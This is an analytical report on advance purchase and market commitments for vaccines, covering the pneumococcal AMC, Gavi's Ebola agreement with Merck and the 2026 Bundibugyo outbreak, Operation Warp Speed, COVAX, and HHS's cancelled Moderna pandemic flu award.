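The best-known result, about 700,000 lives saved, is a modeled estimate. Because prevented deaths can't be counted directly, researchers estimate how many children would have died without the vaccine, then apply its coverage and effectiveness. Kremer and colleagues present the 700,000 as lives already saved among more than 150 million children. In its report for 2019, Gavi gives the same figure as the number of deaths it expected the vaccine to prevent by 2020.

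Boston Consulting Group's independent evaluation, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), gave an earlier estimate of 230,000 to 290,000 deaths averted through 2015, with 49 million children fully immunized by the end of 2014. That is five or six deaths averted for every 1,000 children immunized, compared with about three based on Gavi's figures for 2019. Some of the gap probably reflects changes in the estimated burden of the disease, which researchers had already revised downward by 2015. Surveillance supports the direction of these estimates. In the Manhiça district of Mozambique, for example, researchers recorded falls in pneumonia confirmed by X-ray and in serious infections from the strains in the vaccine.

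Even with this uncertainty, the vaccine was good value. Kremer and colleagues cite a cost of $83 for each disability-adjusted life year saved, which is roughly a year of healthy life that would otherwise be lost to illness or early death. But this measures the value of the vaccine, not of the AMC, because countries might have adopted the vaccine later without it.

### Whether the commitment sped up the rollout

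The two new vaccines reached Gavi countries about a year after they reached rich countries. Gavi told its board that the usual delay was ten years. Boston Consulting Group found that 53 Gavi countries had introduced a pneumococcal vaccine within six years, compared with 19 for the Hib vaccine (against a cause of childhood meningitis) and 19 for the rotavirus vaccine (against severe diarrhea).

Kremer and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the commitment by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's global launch, they divided its coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. This ratio reached one almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They estimated that if the pneumococcal vaccine had followed the slower path,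 67 million infants would have missed it, with a loss of more than 12 million healthy life-years. Shortages were also worse for the rotavirus vaccine, which suggests that its makers expanded their factories more slowly.

Choosing rotavirus as the comparison makes little difference to the estimate. The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* averages coverage in 54 Gavi countries over each vaccine's first 12 years. Coverage was 49% for the pneumococcal vaccine, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. A weighted average of the other three puts coverage without the AMC at 11%, so the estimated gain is 38 percentage points. Using rotavirus alone gives 37.

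These comparisons probably credit the AMC with too much. Snyder and colleagues note that a lack of early funding may have slowed the Hib vaccine, and that safety concerns and changing priorities may have slowed rotavirus. Health workers give the HPV vaccine to older children, whom routine infant programs do not reach. Pneumococcal vaccine also had other advantages. Earlier campaigns had made governments aware of the disease, and WHO had strongly recommended the vaccine. By March 2015, Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of its other money on it, compared with $851 million from the AMC fund. Boston Consulting Group concluded that nobody could attribute the results to the AMC alone. Gavi reported that evaluators who interviewed 71 experts after the pilot ended in 2020 thought demand might have been high without an AMC, but that the AMC had probably raised coverage.

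Kremer and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the AMC's effect, but they argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of faster adoption would have justified the program. Their figures allow a rough test. Vaccinating another 67 million children takes about 200 million doses, which cost about $0.9 billion at $3.50 each plus $1 to administer. Gavi eventually allocated another $1.3 billion in top-ups, bringing the total to $2.2 billion. If the AMC caused the whole gain of 12 million healthy life-years, each one cost about $180.

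The share of the gain that the AMC must have caused to be worthwhile depends on what else the money could have bought. If other health programs would have saved a healthy life-year for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries, the AMC had to cause about 7% of the gain. At $500, it had to cause about a quarter. At $150, the lowest figure that Kremer and colleagues consider, the AMC would not have been worthwhile even if it had caused the entire gain. Their argument therefore holds against a typical health program but not against the most cost-effective ones. The calculation leaves out everything after 2018, including any savings from cheaper suppliers.

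#### What the companies would have done anyway

The AMC does not seem to have sped up vaccine development. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines arrived on the timelines the companies had expected before the AMC began, and the final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC had sped up other candidates. It did credit the AMC with encouraging companies to put several doses in one vial, which lowered the cost of each dose and made it easier to increase supply.

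The evidence is mixed on whether the AMC led companies to build more factory capacity. In 2009 GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. Dalberg found that GSK appeared to have begun planning a large plant there for low-income markets before AMC discussions began. Pfizer seems to have decided to invest in capacity for Gavi countries only after the donors announced the AMC. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies had already planned some expansion and then built more because of the supply agreements.

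Dalberg also estimated what would have happened without the top-up, assuming that a company needed a return of 10–20% a year to take part. A company with low production costs could have earned that by selling 750 million doses at $3.50 each. A company with high costs would have needed at least $4.00 a dose and an investment of no more than $150 million. The top-up may therefore have been unnecessary for one supplier and essential for the other. However, the estimate assumes that countries would have ordered 750 million doses, and the AMC may have helped to create that demand.

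### Early shortages and a late third supplier

Most of the money went to the two companies that already had products. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières made this one of the main objections in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020).

| Company | Yearly commitment (million doses) | Allocated from the fund ($ million) | Share of the fund | Lowest Gavi price in 2024 |
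|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 | 697.5 | 46.5% | $2.75 |
| GSK | 72 | 540 | 36% | $2.90 |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 | 75 | 5% | $1.50 |
| Unallocated in June 2020 | | 187.5 | 12.5% | |

The 2024 prices are from UNICEF's *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024).

Rewarding companies with nearly finished vaccines served the pilot's practical purpose of getting those vaccines to poor countries. But the donors had also hoped to attract new suppliers and lower prices through competition, and they designed the program on the assumption that a third supplier would arrive much sooner than it did. Two Indian companies, the Serum Institute and Panacea Biotec, had already expressed interest when the first contracts began. WHO did not approve the Serum Institute's vaccine until December 2019, even though the Gates Foundation had also given the company development grants. Boston Consulting Group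 took the slow progress of the early candidates as evidence that a promise of later payment has a limited effect on how fast companies can develop a technically difficult product.

To leave room for new manufacturers, UNICEF contracted for fewer doses than Gavi expected countries to need, and after the first round it held back 70% of the fund. As a result, according to Boston Consulting Group, GSK and Pfizer expanded more cautiously than they might have. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. An estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

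MSF blames forecasts that were lower than actual demand, while the final evaluation found them consistently too optimistic. Both may be right about different years. Gavi aimed to provide 200 million doses a year by 2015, but countries received only 133 million that year and no more than 164 million in any year through 2019. Early supply was tight partly because the contracts covered so little of the forecast.

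Kremer and colleagues suggest that holding money back may have helped persuade the Serum Institute to enter the market. If so, children in 23 countries waited longer for a vaccine so that prices could fall later. UNICEF might have avoided some of this tradeoff by contracting for extra doses over a few years instead of ten. It did buy some doses on short-term contracts while companies built capacity, but not enough to prevent the shortages.

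Gavi's annual report for 2019 warned that a new supplier could offer its lowest price only at high volume, while countries would probably not switch until the price was low. The Serum Institute's contract for 10 million doses a year, about 6% of what Gavi countries were buying, was too small to solve this problem. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reported that donors moved all the remaining AMC money to a new fund for Covid-19 vaccines two days after the Serum Institute signed. The Serum Institute's executive director, quoted by MSF, had predicted years earlier that large drug companies would take most of the money, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us."

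Gavi (2020) announced that the AMC had "achieved everything it set out to do" and highlighted the 43% price drop from $3.50 to $2.00. Most of that drop came with the Serum Institute's contract. GSK and Pfizer had cut their prices by only 13% and 17% over the previous decade, and both had bid the maximum of $3.50 in the first two rounds. The final evaluation judged the AMC relatively ineffective at driving price competition, partly because of the subsidy's design.

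The third supplier, the Serum Institute, may matter more outside Gavi countries. It offers its vaccine to middle-income countries through UNICEF for $2.90 to $4.00 a dose, while Pfizer has charged such countries about $15 to $25 for its single-dose vials. MSF also criticized the donors for not requiring companies to share their technology, a requirement that might have brought in other manufacturers earlier.

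### Whether the price was too high

The donors had to set a price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. In early discussions companies suggested $10 to $20 a dose, though this may have been a bargaining position. Dalberg ran a simulation using what the designers knew at the time and estimated that a company with high costs had a 60% chance of accepting a tail price of $3.50. Dalberg considered that reasonable for donors who wanted two suppliers and had decided to set a single maximum price for both. It also found that, in most scenarios, the companies were earning returns within or above the 10–20% range. The returns were generous partly because the donors set one price for companies with different costs.

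MSF argues that the donors could have set a lower price if they had obtained cost data and included more people with industry experience. Kremer and colleagues answer that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company will accept, which may be well above its production cost. A company might refuse a low price, for instance, because it expects richer countries to demand the same one.

They also calculate when a tail price of $2.00 would have been better than $3.50. Each dose yields 0.063 healthy life-years. At the lower price a dose costs the program $3.55, counting the average top-up and delivery but not the country's 20 cents. Let *h* be the number of healthy life-years that a dollar would buy in another program. The lower price is better only if the risk that companies refuse it is less than

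1.50*h* ÷ (0.063 − 3.55*h*).

The acceptable risk is 1.5% if other programs save a healthy life-year for $1,638, and about 25% if they can do it for $150. A donor who could fund the cheaper programs should therefore have bargained much harder.

The formula favors the higher price because it treats a refusal as final. In practice, donors whose $2.00 offer was refused could have raised it, with a year's delay. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, because both stayed in the program when Pfizer's price had fallen to $2.90. Snyder and colleagues' model, however, supports a higher price. When a company's production cost could be anywhere from $3.00 to $4.00 and only the company knew it, raising the tail price from $3.50 to $3.75 increased average supply from 164 million to 200 million doses a year.

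The amount that countries paid may have mattered as much as the price companies received. The copayment was hardly needed as a safeguard against subsidizing an ineffective vaccine, because the pneumococcal vaccine had already worked in trials. Kremer and colleagues calculate that even against the $150 alternative, making the vaccine free would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinated children by about 5%. Judging by India's experience with the Hib vaccine, India's full participation would have raised that number by 53%. So a 9% chance that a free vaccine would have persuaded India to join from the start was enough to justify dropping the 20-cent charge for every country.

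## The Ebola vaccine bought before it was licensed

Unlike the pneumococcal vaccine, an Ebola vaccine has no steady demand, because the disease appears in irregular outbreaks, mostly in poor parts of Africa. It spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, and it kills about half of those it infects. Several related viruses cause it. The largest epidemic, caused by the Zaire virus (which WHO now calls simply Ebola virus), killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. No vaccine was licensed when that epidemic began.

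Gavi pledged during the epidemic to spend $300 million on Ebola vaccine, according to Medical Xpress' *Global Vaccine promises $5 million to develop Ebola vaccine* (2016). In January 2016 it signed an agreement with Merck, the American drug company that had the leading candidate. Scientific American's *Unusual Deal Ensures Ebola Vaccine Supply* pointed out that Gavi had never before committed to buy an unlicensed vaccine.

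### The 2016 agreement

Gavi's *Agreement will help push vaccine towards regulatory approval* (2016) sets out the main terms of its deal with Merck. Gavi paid $5 million towards development. Merck agreed to apply for a license by the end of 2017 and to have 300,000 doses available from May 2016 for trials and emergencies. If regulators approved the vaccine, Gavi could start buying it for a stockpile. In an interview carried by Fox News, Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, told Reuters that companies needed confidence that "there is somebody to buy it."

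Like an advance purchase agreement, the deal named one supplier, but it was much less firm than the pneumococcal donors' binding pledges. Gavi paid $5 million, and the larger purchases depended on a license that Merck did not yet have.

### Why $5 million was enough

Other organizations had already paid for the riskiest part of the work. Canadian scientists developed the vaccine, and Merck and NewLink Genetics, a small American company, held the license to it, according to CIDRAP's *Gavi, Merck ink Ebola vaccine purchase agreement*. The vaccine is a weakened livestock virus that carries a protein from the surface of the Zaire Ebola virus.

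Researchers tested the vaccine in Guinea in 2015, near the end of the epidemic, using a method called ring vaccination. They listed the contacts of each newly confirmed patient and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly assigned each group, or ring, to receive the vaccine either immediately or 21 days later. Kelley (2016) reported that about 4,000 people had received the vaccine and that none fell ill with Ebola more than ten days afterwards. The researchers disregarded earlier cases because the vaccine takes several days to work.

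The randomized comparison gives stronger evidence. Ten days or more after assignment, there were 16 cases in the delayed rings and none among people vaccinated in the immediate rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 100%. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but an ineffective vaccine would rarely produce this result. WHO, the Wellcome Trust, Médecins Sans Frontières and the British, Norwegian and Canadian governments funded the trial.

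The investment condition shows how much this changed Merck's position. The hypothetical firm in earlier examples faces a development cost of $500 million and a 25% chance of success, so it needs a margin of $2 billion if it succeeds. If a successful trial had raised the chance to 90% and only $100 million of work remained, the firm would need a margin of about $110 million. A $300 million pledge could plausibly provide that, but would fall far short of $2 billion.

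The trial needed people who were being exposed to the virus, so Gavi could not have bought the same evidence at any price in a year without an outbreak. ASPR acknowledges that foreign outbreaks are sometimes the only opportunity to run clinical trials of such products.

### Using the doses

Merck began its application to the FDA in November 2018, almost a year after its deadline. But it had the doses, which turned out to matter more than the delay. Ebola broke out in Équateur province in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2018, and again that August in the eastern provinces of North Kivu and Ituri. Health workers used the unlicensed vaccine in both outbreaks, and vaccinated more than 300,000 people in the eastern one, which ended in June 2020 after nearly 3,500 cases and almost 2,300 deaths.

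European and American regulators approved the vaccine, now called Ervebo, in late 2019. WHO prequalified it the same year (Inter Press Service), which allowed United Nations agencies to buy it. In January 2021, five years after signing the agreement, Gavi followed through by announcing an international stockpile of 500,000 doses, bought through UNICEF (Gavi 2021). Low- and lower-middle-income countries eligible for Gavi's help can use it free of charge and receive money towards the cost of vaccinating people.

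It is hard to tell how much of this Merck would have done anyway. The payment was tiny for a company of its size, and Merck also had support from BioShield. Gavi's clearest gain was early access to 300,000 doses, at about $17 each if the whole payment is treated as buying that access. If Gavi had waited for the license before making any arrangement, health workers might have had far fewer doses in 2018.

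The United States sent Ervebo to several African outbreaks and continues to buy it, partly to keep the factory running. ASPR expects the Strategic National Stockpile to take over the cost in fiscal 2027, at $49.7 million a year. Two antibody treatments for Ebola would each add $100 million a year, INMAZEB from 2027 and EBANGA from 2029. If the stockpile's budget matched the president's 2026 request, the three products would use a third of it in 2029. All three are approved only against the Zaire virus.

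### The Bundibugyo outbreak

Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in Uganda in 2007. It caused a second outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in 2012. Together the two outbreaks infected about 200 people, and the virus did not cause another known outbreak for 14 years.

On May 15, 2026, the Congolese government declared an outbreak in Ituri, one of the provinces where health workers had used Ervebo in 2018. The next day, WHO's director-general declared it an international emergency. The table uses WHO's counts, the latest from *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

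| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in DR Congo | Confirmed deaths | New confirmed cases a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | 83 | 9 | |
| July 30 | 3,605 | 1,587 | 50 |
| August 26 | 5,794 | 2,786 | 81 |
| October 20 | 9,704 | 4,687 | 71 |
| November 17 | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| December 2 | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

The May figures understate the outbreak's size, because WHO also counted 746 suspected cases at the time. By the end of July, it was the largest Ebola outbreak the country had ever reported, according to WHO. Cases have risen more slowly since August, although some of that month's increase came from wider testing and a backlog of reports. Uganda had 20 cases and France had one. In October, Kenya and Nigeria confirmed imported cases, and eight contacts of Kenya's first patient also caught the virus, WHO reported.

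Health workers are struggling to find and monitor people whom patients may have infected. In the eight weeks to early December, they followed up 79–84% of known contacts each week, below the target of 95%. Fighting, displacement and fear keep response teams out of some communities. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to November 17 happened outside treatment centers.

A licensed Bundibugyo vaccine would have protected health workers and the contacts they reached, but it would not have solved these problems. Ring vaccination works only if health workers can find the contacts of infected people. The 2018 epidemic in the same provinces lasted almost two years even though health workers had a highly effective vaccine against the Zaire virus. The current outbreak, without a licensed vaccine, has already infected more than three times as many people. Professor Steve Ahuka-Mundeke,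 who manages the Congolese response, said in CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), "For years, we had a vaccine for Zaire Ebola, but nothing for Bundibugyo."

### Testing vaccines during the outbreak

The international stockpile held Ervebo, but nobody knew whether a vaccine based on a protein from the Zaire virus would protect people against Bundibugyo virus. WHO's vaccine advisers met twice in May and again on July 31, when they reviewed new experiments in monkeys and ferrets. WHO published their recommendation to test Ervebo in a randomized trial. Ervebo's safety record allowed it to go straight to a late-stage trial (Gavi, 2026).

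The group that manages the stockpile then released an initial 70,000 doses at the Congolese government's request, according to WHO (2026). Health workers began receiving them on August 27, before the trial had started. In guidance issued on August 31, WHO said the evidence was still insufficient to determine whether the vaccine gave people meaningful protection.

The trial, called Tumaini, gave its first vaccination on October 26, as Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reported. It tests several vaccines and, like the trial in Guinea, uses rings of contacts. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, is paying for it with help from several governments.

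The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus joined on November 30. The University of Oxford developed it with the Serum Institute of India, using the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. It had entered human trials in July, as Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) describes. CEPI is also funding a Moderna vaccine that should join soon.

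Oxford moved quickly by the usual standards of vaccine development, but no one in the efficacy trial received its candidate until 199 days after the outbreak was declared. By then nearly 6,000 people had died.

Ervebo took 164 days to reach the trial, although it was already licensed and stockpiled. Researchers could have done the animal experiments at any time after 2019, for a small fraction of the cost of a new vaccine, and WHO's advisers would then have had the results in May. If Tumaini shows that Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo virus, much of the delay will have come from missing evidence.

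### What a narrow promise leaves out

Gavi's agreement covered a single vaccine against the Zaire virus, and Merck delivered it. Neither the agreement nor the license, stockpile and American purchases that followed gave Merck a reason to work on the related viruses, since all of them concerned the same vaccine.

BioShield's rules probably did not cause the gap. They require a material threat determination, and ASPR lists that determination under "Ebolavirus," a name that covers the whole group. BARDA is also funding two vaccine candidates for Sudan virus and two for Marburg virus, a more distant relative. Under ASPR's July 2026 budget plan, BARDA is to start work on Bundibugyo candidates "as needed" during the current outbreak.

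The Marburg program shows that an unlicensed vaccine can enter a trial within weeks of an outbreak if its development was funded beforehand. Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak on November 14, 2025, and asked the United States for an experimental vaccine a week later. BARDA had already funded the vaccine's development, and HHS approved the transfer of up to 2,500 doses. A trial began on December 8, 24 days after the first confirmed cases.

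That outbreak ended after only 14 confirmed cases, so the trial, which had vaccinated 527 people, could not show whether the vaccine worked. A supplier whose payment depended on a license might wait decades for an outbreak large enough to prove its vaccine works, unless regulators accepted animal evidence instead. For viruses this rare, a buyer may do better to pay for experimental doses that are ready to test, as Gavi did with Merck.

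### The case for naming one virus

Limiting the promise to the Zaire virus had advantages in 2016. Researchers could test the vaccine against that virus because it was spreading in Guinea, but they had no way then to test protection against Sudan or Bundibugyo virus in people. If Gavi had insisted on a vaccine that worked against all three, Merck would have needed a new product and new studies, and there might have been no doses ready in 2018. The price would also have been far higher than $5 million.

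The Zaire virus was also the obvious priority, because it had just caused more than 28,000 cases in one epidemic, compared with about 200 known cases of Bundibugyo disease. A donor that judges spending by the number of lives saved could reasonably have prepared only for Zaire.

An example with invented numbers shows how difficult the choice is. Suppose a donor spends $50 million to take a vaccine for one rare virus through early trials and fill a reserve of doses, then $5 million a year to maintain the reserve, for a total of $150 million over 20 years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of an outbreak as deadly as the present one in that time, and that the reserve would prevent 2,000 deaths, about a third of the toll so far. The donor can then expect to prevent 200 deaths, at $750,000 each. If each prevented death saves 30 years of healthy life, the donor pays $25,000 per healthy life-year,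 about 15 times the $1,638 benchmark used for the pneumococcal vaccine.

The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting the outbreak, the damage to trade and routine health care, and the risk that the virus spreads much further. A government that fears imported cases would give these more weight than a charity that could spend the money on childhood vaccines. The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an outbreak, which nobody could have estimated well from two small outbreaks.

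A buyer can write a separate, narrow specification for each virus, rather than covering only one or accepting an untestable promise to cover them all. It can pay for licensing and a large stockpile of a vaccine against the most dangerous virus, and for a few thousand experimental doses with an agreed trial plan for each of the others. It could also require the supplier of a licensed vaccine to test it in animals against the related viruses. These steps would not have guaranteed a working Bundibugyo vaccine in May 2026, but they could have saved months of preparation.

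The question of who will pay is now coming up again for Bundibugyo. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine for trials and wider use. If the vaccine works, any leftover doses could form a reserve, but someone will have to replace them as they expire.

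## mRNA vaccines: advance purchases for Covid-19 and cancelled contracts for pandemic influenza

In 2020 governments had to buy a vaccine for a pandemic that had already begun. The first two that US regulators authorized, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA). The mRNA carries instructions for making a piece of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognize. The US government ordered both vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Less than five years later, it cancelled Moderna's award for an mRNA vaccine against a possible flu pandemic.

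### Why firms needed orders during a pandemic

Once a pandemic is under way, the investment condition is easy to meet. The hypothetical firm in earlier sections spends $500 million for a 25% chance at a product that would earn $5 billion in an attack. If the attack is already happening, the firm can expect to earn $1.25 billion on average, so it would go ahead without any promise.

But the firm would probably wait for trial results before making the vaccine in bulk, because the doses are worthless if the trial fails. Each month of waiting means more deaths and lost economic output, and the firm would earn only a small part of what an earlier vaccine is worth to the public. An advance order can pay the firm to start production during the trials.

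The United States bought Covid-19 vaccines in advance through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense that began in May 2020. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the program, reports awards of about $12.8 billion from March to November 2020. They covered development, manufacturing and an initial 600 million doses, or about $21 a dose. By mid-March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six companies.

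| Company | Technology | US money for development | Status on March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | No | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Yes | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Yes | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Yes | First phase 3 results announced |
| Novavax | Protein | Yes | Phase 3 results from Britain only |
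| Sanofi | Protein | Yes | In phase 2 |

If each of the six vaccines had an independent 30% chance of success, a government that backed only one would have a 70% chance of ending up with none that worked, compared with about 12% if it backed all six. The chances were not independent, because vaccines that share a technology can fail for the same reason. Officials therefore spread their choices across three technologies, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes.

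The companies still shared contractors. Emergent, the maker of the anthrax vaccine, produced the main ingredients of both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 its Baltimore plant mixed up the two and ruined millions of Janssen doses. Catalent filled vials for Janssen and Moderna.

### Pfizer's order and the other five awards

In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, or $1.95 billion. Under terms similar to those of the contract that ruined VaxGen, Pfizer would receive the money only if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine and the company delivered it.

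Pfizer could accept those terms because it was one of the world's largest drug companies and could pay for the trials and factories itself. Its vaccine was about to enter a large trial, and it had no reason to worry about demand. BioNTech also had up to €375 million from the German government for the vaccine's development, though none from Warp Speed.

The other five companies took US money for some of their development work, including trials. In return, they let officials into their factories to watch for production problems. GAO reports that officials had less insight into Pfizer's work. A buyer that pays only for results may learn about delivery problems late, which matters a great deal when it is planning a national vaccination campaign.

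The orders got vaccine to the public quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus |
| March 2020 | Moderna's vaccine enters its first human trial |
| March–April 2020 | HHS makes its first awards, to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi |
| July 2020 | Pfizer receives its order for 100 million doses |
| December 14, 2020 | US vaccinations begin, three days after the first authorization |
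| March 27, 2021 | Health workers have given 147.8 million doses |
| April 1, 2021 | The government has bought 1.2 billion doses |

The three-day gap was possible only because Pfizer had made doses before regulators authorized them. The rollout still fell short of expectations at first. State officials often did not know how many doses they would receive, and no purchase contract could have solved that problem.

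Officials placed most of the orders before they knew which vaccines would work or how many doses people would need, which helps explain why they bought an amount that looks wasteful in hindsight, 1.2 billion doses for about 330 million people. The FDA authorized Novavax's vaccine only in July 2022 and never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's.

### The research before 2020

Moderna could start a human trial about nine weeks after scientists published the sequence because of earlier research, not Warp Speed's money. Public funders had paid for much of that research over the previous two decades. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke a damaging immune reaction. Researchers at NIH and several universities, studying the earlier coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, learned how to hold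 its spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Both mRNA vaccines used these discoveries.

BARDA had also agreed in 2016 to pay Moderna up to $125 million to develop a Zika vaccine. This push funding would look like a failure if BARDA were judged only by its finished products, because no Zika vaccine has reached the market. But the work gave Moderna experience in making and testing vaccines. A promise in 2010 to buy a coronavirus vaccine would probably have done little for this research, since nobody could yet have specified the product and no company could have estimated the cost.

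### COVAX

Poorer countries tried to get vaccines through COVAX, which Gavi, WHO and CEPI set up in 2020. Donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income countries through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC). The name is misleading because an advance market commitment is an offer open to all manufacturers, and Gavi used much of the money for advance purchase agreements with particular ones.

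By the end of 2020, the fund had raised about $2.4 billion, while the United States had awarded more than five times as much for less than a tenth as many people. Wealthy governments had the money when companies were allocating their first production, so they could sign large contracts early. COVAX also relied heavily on AstraZeneca's vaccine, much of it made by the Serum Institute of India. When cases surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government restricted exports.

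The first COVAX delivery reached Ghana on February 24, 2021, ten weeks after vaccinations began in the United States. COVAX had aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of that year but supplied less than half. It had supplied nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

By then demand had fallen. Donors eventually contributed more than $10 billion, and about $2.6 billion remained unspent in 2023. Gavi is using part of the remainder for a program worth up to $1.2 billion to encourage vaccine production in Africa. The program pays manufacturers when WHO approves their vaccines and when they supply doses that Gavi has ordered.

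COVAX therefore had too little money in 2020 and too much in 2023. A donor that wants poor countries to get vaccines early in the next pandemic would have to commit money before the pandemic starts, or at least have it ready to spend in the first weeks.

### An award for a flu pandemic that has not happened

Officials had a chance to buy vaccines earlier for H5N1 bird flu, which is widespread in wild birds and poultry and has spread to American cattle. Gavi's *How a rapid-response bird flu vaccine trial is shaping global preparedness* counts 116 confirmed human cases of H5 flu worldwide since 2024, almost all caught from animals. The fear is that the virus will begin to spread easily between people.

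Moderna began testing an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu, called mRNA-1018, in 2023. In July 2024 BARDA awarded the company $176 million to develop mRNA vaccines for pandemic flu. The agreement included options for the government to switch the work to other diseases, according to CIDRAP's *HHS awards Moderna $176 million to develop mRNA H5 avian flu vaccine*. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, HHS added $590 million for late-stage trials and work on other pandemic flu vaccines, bringing the total to $766 million.

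The Trump administration told Moderna it was reviewing all inherited contracts, according to pharmaphorum's *Moderna's $760m-plus flu vaccine contracts are nixed by HHS*. On May 28, 2025, the company announced that HHS had ended the award. Press reports differ about how much HHS cancelled. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) gives the full $766 million, while CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* gives only the $590 million added in January. The $766 million is the value of the two awards, not the amount the government saved, since Moderna may already have spent some of the first.

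HHS also gave up its right to buy the vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS axes Moderna's $590M pandemic bird flu vaccine contract*. Such a right can be valuable in a pandemic, when buyers compete for the first doses.

Moderna released its early trial results on the same day. The company said about 98% of participants had reached antibody levels associated with protection three weeks after their second dose, according to Axios' *HHS cancels Moderna's $590M bird flu vaccine award* (2025). Antibody levels are indirect evidence, since nobody can test how well a vaccine prevents pandemic flu until there is a pandemic. But the result would have justified the next trial, so disappointing data cannot explain the cancellation.

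### The government's reasons

HHS cited scientific and ethical concerns about mRNA vaccines when it ended the Moderna award, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2025). On August 5, 2025, HHS announced it was also winding down 22 BARDA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." He promised to move the money to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, such as those made from whole viruses. BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, though HHS said its other uses of mRNA would continue.

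Kennedy's argument has some basis. Covid-19 vaccines' protection against infection fades within months and weakens as the virus changes. But they protect better and for longer against severe illness and death, which is the main reason to vaccinate people in a pandemic. A later review found substantial benefits and rare serious harms, according to CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective*. Syra Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called the decision a dangerous reversal that would put millions of lives at risk.

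Kennedy's claim that mRNA vaccines do not work against flu is now hard to defend. On August 5, 2026, a year after his announcement, the FDA, which is part of HHS, approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu (date from ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*, 2026). In a clinical trial, the vaccine was up to 27% more effective than a standard flu shot (Cameron, *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*).

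The seasonal trial undercuts the general objection to using mRNA against flu. It does not prove that an H5 vaccine would work, because people have some immunity to seasonal strains from past infections and almost none to H5.

The announcement also left out speed, which is much of the case for using mRNA vaccines in a pandemic. CEPI (2025) explains that manufacturers grow the virus for conventional flu vaccines in eggs or cells, which can take months. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine within days of receiving a virus's genetic sequence. The government aims to have finished flu vaccine ready within 12 weeks of declaring a pandemic. ASPR estimates that preparing for pandemic flu will require $15.65 billion over five years, more than for any other single threat. The cancelled Moderna awards were worth about 5% of that. The flu section of ASPR's plan mentions whole-virus and nanoparticle vaccines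 but not mRNA.

Dependence on mRNA would have been a fair concern. A country with no alternative would be in trouble if a rare side effect appeared or if people refused the vaccine because they distrusted the technology. Warp Speed addressed that risk by funding several technologies at once.

### What happened to the vaccine in 2026

In December 2025 CEPI agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million to a phase 3 trial of mRNA-1018. In return, Moderna promised poorer countries 20% of its capacity to make the vaccine in a pandemic, at affordable prices. The trial started in Britain in April 2026 and is enrolling about 4,000 adults there and in the United States. It measures safety and immune response. Moderna plans to support its license application with data from its seasonal flu trial as well.

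CEPI's contribution is less than a tenth of the $590 million that HHS withdrew, though the HHS award also covered other vaccines. In 2024, officials expected phase 3 trials to begin as early as 2025, so the cancellation may have delayed them by up to a year. The United States will also have no reserved priority for doses if H5N1 starts to spread between people. BARDA still plans to store older types of pandemic flu vaccine, which might protect some people while companies make a better-matched one.

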